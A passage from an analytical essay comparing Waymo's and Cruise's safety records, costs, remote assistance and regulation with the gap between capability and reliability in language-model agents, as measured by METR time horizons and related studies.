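In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's 90%. Part of the gap is because the 35% includes crashes without injuries. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may explain some of the rest, since it raises the human benchmark. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo 4% worse than human drivers, on a small sample. The researchers also had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, and they kept only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies. A different judgement would change the 68%, though probably not enough to bring it to zero.

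Critics have raised other objections:

- Many Waymo cars are empty between rides, so they carry fewer people who could get hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.
- The average human driver is sometimes drunk and often has an old car. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people in recent models, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. That deals with the old cars but not with the drunk drivers.
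- Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found mixed or unclear fault in only four, apart from a few in which the Waymo had stopped in a bad place or for no clear reason. The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, but data on crash types are consistent with its findings. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, while its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. A careful driver can more easily avoid causing a crash at an intersection than avoid being hit from behind, though braking for no good reason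 can also provoke a rear-end crash.

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two driverless fleets then operating in San Francisco, using about a million miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers, and Cruise crashed far more often. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes.

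When mileage data is missing, researchers can compare the mix of crash types instead, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. The results are consistent with Waymo's, and intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share than they do for human drivers. But a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

### What the record shows about deaths

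At RAND's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 3.0 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. By the end of August 2026 Waymo had probably driven about 305 million miles, which raises the expected number of deaths to 3.3.

Reyes Law, a law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and found no proof that a Waymo caused any of them. News reports describe three:

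- In January 2025, a crash involving several vehicles in San Francisco became the first fatal one to involve a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area.
- In September 2025, a motorcycle struck a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, Understanding AI reports.
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

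Waymo's cars have therefore been in about as many fatal crashes as the national death rate would predict, but three crashes are too few to show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than average. Three fatal crashes in 305 million miles are compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 2.9 per 100 million miles, or from 80% below the national rate to more than two and a half times it.

The comparison is also rough. The national rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. Waymo notes that American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If that also held for fatal crashes, average drivers would have been in about six over the same distance. Even then, they would be in three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

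The three crashes should count even though other people seem to have caused them. The human benchmark includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison that dropped these crashes would have to remove those drivers too.

The fall in serious injuries is encouraging, but it doesn't show that deaths fell by as much. The first two fatal crashes happened before July 2026, so they should be among the roughly three crashes in Waymo's most severe category. If so, most of the crashes in that category were fatal, although three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern.

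Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. It has had three fatal crashes, so it would have to reach about 710 million miles without a fourth to claim with 95% confidence that it beats the 1.09 rate. At four million miles a week, that would take until the summer of 2028.

### The cost of waiting

If a regulator had required 275 million miles without a fatality before the first driverless ride, Waymo's service would not exist, and we would not have evidence that it injures fewer people than human drivers do. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes a broader argument against waiting. It quotes Mark Rosekind, who pointed out in 2016, as head of NHTSA, that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before.

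The argument rests on the model Kalra and Groves (2017) describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. They compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, using 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Early release saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all of them. Over 30 years it saved more lives under every combination of conditions they tried, sometimes hundreds of thousands more, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

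A fixed 10% improvement can't produce savings that large. Even if driverless cars had taken over all American driving on the first day, that improvement would have saved about 106,000 lives in 30 years. The larger savings are possible only if the cars keep improving after release and releasing them sooner makes them improve sooner. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023, which gives this some support. But a company could also learn a good deal from supervised testing, which would reduce what it gains from early release.

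The public also has to accept the deaths that occur while the cars improve, and Semafor doubts that it will. When a Waymo allegedly ran over a cat in San Francisco, some people called for the company's cars to be taken off the road, and Semafor thinks a single death that was Waymo's fault could shut the company down. If one early crash set the industry back by years, a cautious start could save more lives than a fast one.

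A regulator who accepted the argument would still have to determine when a car was 10% safer. Showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, according to the method Kalra had published a year earlier. Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year, so it would need about 255 years.

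## How much of the delay came from cost, human help and regulation?

A driverless taxi saves a driver's pay, but its operator has to buy sensors and computers and employ people to look after the car. Driverless taxis might have been late because they cost too much, because they still needed human help, or because governments kept them off the road. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, so problems that arose only after that can't explain why the first service was late, though they may have slowed the spread of driverless taxis.

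### What a ride costs

Waymo doesn't publish its costs. Alphabet combines them with the costs of its other side businesses, and the group lost about $4.4 billion in 2024. GM reported a loss of about $2.7 billion on Cruise for 2023. Much of that money paid for development, which costs about the same whether a company runs ten cars or ten thousand, so these losses are a poor guide to the cost of a ride.

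The cost of the car is easier to estimate. In its 2026 reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey, Waymo reported a fleet of just over 3,000 cars and 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 6,900 trips per car each year. If a car with all its equipment costs $150,000 (an assumed figure) and lasts five years, it adds about $4.30 to the cost of each ride. A single lidar sensor on an early test car cost about $75,000, and Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the price by 90% by building its own. Even at the old price, one sensor would add only about $2.20 per ride on a car this busy.

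The costs of each city are harder to spread over many rides. Before Waymo can charge for rides in a city, it needs a detailed map, a depot with chargers, and test drivers to check the software on local streets. After that it needs mechanics, cleaners and security guards. Suppose all this costs $10 million a year, again an invented figure. That would add about $2.90 to each ride with 500 cars and about $29 with 50. The real costs would grow somewhat with the fleet, but a small fleet in a new city probably loses money for a while. Waymo has several fleets that small, and can afford them after raising money in February 2026.

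### Why Uber, Ford and GM stopped

Uber gave its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Uber's ride business had shrunk in the pandemic, the company had promised investors a profit, and its self-driving programme had struggled since the death in Tempe. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had funded together. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and turned to driver assistance. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

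GM ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) reports that Cruise had by then cost more than $10 billion since 2016.

All three exits came after Waymo opened in Phoenix, so they can't have caused the dates missed before then. They were also partly a result of the delay, since a company that plans to earn fares in 2019 and still has none in 2022 has to pay its engineers for three more years, and its owners may reasonably doubt the next date. The exits did slow the spread of driverless services, because Cruise had been the only American company with a public driverless service to rival Waymo's.

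### How much help the cars get

The rules for remote staff differ between companies. These are the arrangements that four of them described to Markey in February and March 2026:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths. A tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph had seen use only in training | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
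| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | United States |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give advice only | Texas and Pennsylvania |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven self-driving companies the office asked refused to reveal how often remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests for help matters little, because its software resolves the vast majority before a person answers, and said that requests per mile had fallen over time.

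Cruise disclosed more, though only under pressure. In November 2023 it confirmed that its cars got remote help every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023). Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said its cars received this help for 2–4% of driving time, and The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that there was one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

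Press reports at the time also said Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, which some readers took to mean 1.5 remote operators. Cruise's own ratio was one remote assistant per 15 to 20 cars. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so that ratio works out to roughly a quarter of an employee per car. If it is right, the rest of the workers must have done other jobs, though they still added to the cost of each car. DSHR's Blog (2023) estimated that staff and equipment cost $306 per car per day if the workers earned what Uber's drivers do.

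#### Does Waymo need help every few miles?

Brooks believed that Waymo's cars got frequent human help, and Waymo's staffing is compatible with his belief. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for more than four million miles of driving a week. If its cars got help every five miles, each assistant would handle about 68 requests an hour, or one every 53 seconds. Waymo says the interactions typically last only seconds, so the team could handle that many requests.

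California's count of one remote assistance stop in about 200 miles also leaves it unclear how often staff help the cars. The state's definition of a stoppage covers only stops of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. If the count uses that definition, it leaves out every question that staff answered quickly. It may also include stops in which the car would have moved on by itself, since Waymo (2026) told the regulator that it can't always identify these without reviewing each stop. Staff could be answering a question anywhere from once every few miles to once every few hundred miles.

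The cost of the service depends more on the number of remote assistants than on the number of questions they answer. Keeping 70 assistants on duty all week for 400,000 rides comes to 1.8 minutes of paid time per ride, or about 90 cents at an assumed $30 an hour. Halving the number of assistants would save less than cutting $20,000 from the price of the car. This is a reason to doubt Brooks's prediction that the rate of human intervention will determine whether driverless taxis make a profit. Vogt said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote help 2–4% of the time, which was already low enough that a further cut wouldn't save much.

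Karpathy told Patel that driverless cars are a little deceptive because companies have moved the people out of sight. Some of the people have been moved, but most of the driving labour has gone, since Waymo has one remote assistant for about 43 cars and a conventional taxi has one driver per car. The remaining labour is mostly on the ground, and Waymo told Markey that its remote team is small compared with its local workforce of mechanics, depot staff and others. Brooks also describes less formal help through an app called Honk, which Waymo uses to pay people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

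Remote help probably let the first services start earlier. Cruise's cars carried the public with nobody at the wheel while getting help every four to five miles. Without remote staff, Cruise would have had to keep a driver in each car until the software could handle the situations where it needed help.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They handled the dark traffic lights without notable trouble for the first few hours, but their requests for remote confirmation began to pile up at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

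Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them due to ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of the stops, so staff or others had to fetch it in fewer than 64 cases. The main problem was a rule that made the software request human confirmation before crossing at a traffic light that was out, even though it could usually cross without help.

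A team of assistants that is large enough on an ordinary day can quickly fall behind when many cars have the same problem at once. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could give 140 answers a minute, which is plenty when cars ask at different times. If all 829 cars asked at once, the last would wait nearly six minutes, and by then it might be blocking others.

Early in 2026, Waymo gave officials two differing accounts of what its cars do while they wait for remote help. It told Markey that the software keeps making its own decisions. It told the California regulator that a car unsure about a traffic light that is out waits until an assistant responds. Both can be true, because a stationary car is still making decisions, and it may be safe even though it is in the way. Aurora told Markey that its trucks will pull off the freeway safely if nobody replies. That is a good fallback for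 one truck, but it would work poorly for hundreds of taxis in a gridlocked city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and was now changing them to suit a larger fleet. Brooks reads the checks as a debugging feature that Waymo should have removed before the fleet grew. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These fixes are sensible, but they deal with power cuts, and an earthquake or a mobile network failure could produce a different surge of requests.

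Some of the burden fell on the city. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that supervisors showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised and that both sides agreed the company relied too much on first responders to clear its cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued that governments should regulate remote assistance.

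### How Cruise lost its permit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, but it failed to detect that she was underneath, classified the event as a side collision, and pulled over at up to 7 mph, dragging her along the street. Remote assistants couldn't have prevented this, because the car began to move before a three-second video reached them, according to Fortune (2024).

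The next day, Cruise showed state officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise didn't mention the second movement and that the department learned of it from another agency. Cruise publicly maintained that it had shared the footage promptly.

Cruise employees tried to play the full video for NHTSA in a call, but the part with the dragging failed to play, and they didn't describe it. That afternoon Cruise gave NHTSA the complete video and a written report that left out the dragging. A second report, ten days after the crash, didn't correct the omission. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

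California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Nobody outside the DMV knows whether the first reason alone would have been enough for a suspension. *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns* reports that Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, including in states that hadn't asked it to. GM stopped funding Cruise fourteen months after the suspension.

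Waymo kept driving on the same streets throughout. The state had lost confidence in Cruise but not in driverless cars generally, although San Francisco's government was more hostile to them. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the suspension and asked the state to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for the industry. The city couldn't reverse the approval itself because California leaves these permits to state agencies.

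### Did strict rules slow the cars down?

If rules were the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have appeared first and spread fastest where the rules were loosest. They did appear first in Arizona, where the rules were loose. The state's governor invited companies to test there in 2015 and explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside in March 2018. But Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs until two and a half years later. Permission came first in Arizona, although Musk had expected regulators to lag behind the technology by at least a year.

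Texas is an even clearer case of delay without a legal barrier. A 2017 state law allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from writing their own rules, but the first driverless taxi service there didn't open until the end of 2022, in Austin. It took five years because no company had a car it was willing to send out without a driver.

California was slower to give permission. It created its rules for paid driverless rides only in November 2020, and Cruise got a permit in mid-2022. That December, Cruise applied to operate at all hours with an initial 100 cars (Cruise, 2022), and it waited about eight months for approval. In August 2023 the state also let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, with no limit on area, hours or fleet size. The city objected to this decision in its *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19144*.

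Strict rules may have delayed driverless taxis in San Francisco by a year or two compared with Phoenix, though San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive. The rules didn't keep companies away from California, which has more of Waymo's cars than any other state because its cities have many potential customers and Waymo is based there. Rules matter most where they amount to a ban. At the start of 2026, New York still required a person at the wheel, which kept driverless taxis out of the country's largest taxi market regardless of how good the software was.

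### Which causes mattered when

Most of the delay before October 2020 came from the driving problem, because the companies did not yet have a car they trusted to run without a driver. Arizona had already removed the legal obstacle, GM and Alphabet were both spending heavily, and remote staff could help with some situations the cars couldn't handle. The pandemic probably added a few months, since Waymo suspended its Phoenix rides in March 2020.

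Those years are harder to divide between handling rare situations and validation, because only Waymo knows when its car became good enough and how long it then spent checking. Waymo didn't wait for statistical proof about deaths, which it still lacks. But it kept drivers in most of its cars while it tested, and it must have spent part of that time gathering evidence about software that was already safe enough.

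Since 2020, cost and capital have mattered much more. Regulation can't explain why Waymo began adding cities much faster in 2026, because most of the new cities are in states that had allowed driverless cars for years, and Texas tightened its law that year. New money and proven software both helped, but their effects are hard to separate because investors presumably based their decisions on Waymo's record as well as its plans.

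Rare situations have continued to hold the service back, sometimes by prompting regulators to act. The mishandled construction zones led to California's freeway ban, and Cruise lost its permit after its car misread a collision. A more lenient regulator might have let both companies continue, but their cars would still have had these faults.

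## Do language models show the same gap between capability and reliability?

Language models show a similar gap on tests of software work. The tasks they complete half the time are several times longer than those they complete 80% of the time, and probably hundreds of times longer than those they would complete 99% of the time. Researchers have measured the gap reasonably well up to 80% success, but estimates for higher success rates depend on which curve they fit. Companies have adopted the models quickly despite the gap.

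### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

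1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent, which is a model with software tools, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at each task length.

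The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h·4^(−1/β). If β is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's May 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. METR warned at the time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

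METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, and it deserves more caution than the older figures because METR estimated the human times for the added tasks.

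The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that would shift a forecast date by only about five months.

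A work-week horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's job for a week. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so an experienced employee could often finish faster. Most real work lacks a precise specification and a program to score it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, including self-driving, using less robust data. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

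### From 50% to 99.9%

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposed a way to calculate one instead.

Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, because the agent has to get through both halves. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

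If T50 is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is

T(p) = T50 × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column shows how long it would take for the agent's successors to do 40-hour tasks at each success rate, assuming that each horizon doubles every four months.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length | Time until it reaches 40 hours |
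|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 12.9 hours | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6.1 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes | 2.0 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes | 3.1 years |

In the model, each further nine of reliability divides the task length by ten and takes the same additional 13 months. Ord used the seven-month doubling time that METR had then reported, and estimated that it would take about four years to reach 99% reliability and six to reach 99.9%.

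The delay is therefore short if the trend continues, but the disengagement records of Cruise and Waymo both improved more slowly after their early gains. METR hasn't measured horizons at high success rates, but it expects them to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon because the 80% horizon has.

### Do the measured horizons fit?

Ord's model predicts that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is 0.32 times as long as the one at 50%, which can be checked against METR's figures. Ord quotes METR's figures for both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays them for GPT-5.

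| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At most 0.19 |

All four ratios fall below 0.32. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times METR's figure, and at least five hours for Mythos Preview. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, which would still be only a quarter of its 50% horizon.

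These figures are a weaker test than they seem because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, and a small change in its slope can change the ratio between the horizons a lot. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that restrains the parameters of a fit. Regularisation usually flattens this kind of curve, so the mistake may have exaggerated the gap in the first three rows.

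Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data and found a steeper curve for GPT-5 (β = 1.11), which implies a ratio of 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. Zhao also selected the tasks somewhat differently, so METR's correction may not explain the whole change. The Mythos Preview figures, which METR published after the correction, still fall short of Ord's model.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the failure rate rise or fall during a task. Hamilton used a Weibull curve:

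chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The constant s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with a k below 1 does better than Ord's original model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. Its 99% horizon is therefore shorter than 1/69 of its 50% horizon.

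How much shorter depends on the curve. The next table assumes that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. The second and third curves also match its 80% horizon. The last two columns again assume that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Years until 99% reaches 16 hours | Years until 99.9% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 14 minutes | 83 seconds | 2.0 | 3.1 |
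| METR's curve | 4 minutes | 16 seconds | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Weibull | 2 minutes | 4 seconds | 2.9 | 4.6 |

METR's curve and the Weibull agree on time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, but differ by a factor of two at 99% and almost four at 99.9%. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as that from METR's curve. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible before looking at the data, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The forecast dates differ much less than the horizons because exponential growth soon makes up a factor of two. At 99.9%, the dates still differ by eighteen months, which matters to anyone planning to replace staff.

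Even the assumption of a steady doubling time may be too simple. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds at 99% success, the 99% horizon might grow quickly to half an hour and then slow down.

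### Does the agent fail at random, or on particular tasks?

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half. METR found a mix of the two on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, where the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Differences between tasks can also create the falling failure rate that Hamilton found. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. It will complete 72% of one-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single constant rate would then predict 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent will complete 25%, nearly all from the easier group. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though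 it is constant within each group.

Zhao proves that we can't distinguish these explanations using METR's curve alone, however precisely METR measures it. For many models, a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task could produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can help, because an agent that fails at random will often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

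Agents repeat their results more often than a single constant failure rate would imply. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. In a separate analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría estimated that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all four of its attempts is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Ord's first model would make it four times shorter.

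Users who learn which tasks an agent handles can rely on it for those tasks more than its overall success rate suggests. But retrying the other tasks will help less than that rate suggests, and users may not know in advance whether the agent can handle a new task.

In the repeated attempts, Zhao found no sign that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggest that it rises, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. The newer data are less clear, and the apparent rise disappears for the strongest models when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. To settle the question, an experiment would need to give agents shorter and longer versions of the same task.

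### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability more broadly than METR does. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent might issue a refund or change a booking.

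The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were. Twelve measures grouped the results under four headings:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed formats.
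- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

The overall score averages the first three. The researchers left safety out because one catastrophic error could disappear in an average.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents became better at stating an appropriate level of confidence and broke fewer rules, but they remained inconsistent, and many still did worse when the researchers reworded a request. On GAIA, they did not get noticeably better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

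A flat reliability score doesn't mean that agents fail as often as before, because the researchers deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average across tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at every task scores 0.36. So does one that succeeds on 80%, although it fails a quarter as often. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. The study is good evidence that better agents remain hard to predict, but it can't show how many nines they have gained.

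The study also covers only two tests, with one software set-up for each, and averaging its twelve measures differently could give a different trend. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released after the study, answered 62.5% of questions on a financial-analysis test correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would mean 91% success on a single attempt. The model could equally have a fixed 62.5% of questions that it always gets right and always get the rest wrong.

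### Test scores and finished work

Agents do much worse on the work that AI companies give them. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. So the 50% horizon on this work is probably no more than about three hours, compared with a work week on METR's tests.

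Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments to train and test models and 25% at writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff moved on to harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

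Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September figures. OpenAI changed its method before November, so that share may not apply to the later results.

Naam uses the same company data to argue that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His 16-minute figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

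Part of that gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Naam notes that experts in a field may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. His claim that the gap is widening is less certain, because it covers only June to October and the mix of tasks may have changed.

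Other tests of real work had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models learn well from tasks that a program can check, but it is hard to write a program that checks whether a research idea is good.

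More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

Unreliable code could explain this, since someone has to find and fix the mistakes, but perfect code could also produce the same figures. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The other 64% takes as long as before, so releases rise by 30%. The study therefore shows that measures of activity overstate finished output, but the totals alone can't show how much of the difference comes from errors.

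### Fast adoption of imperfect models

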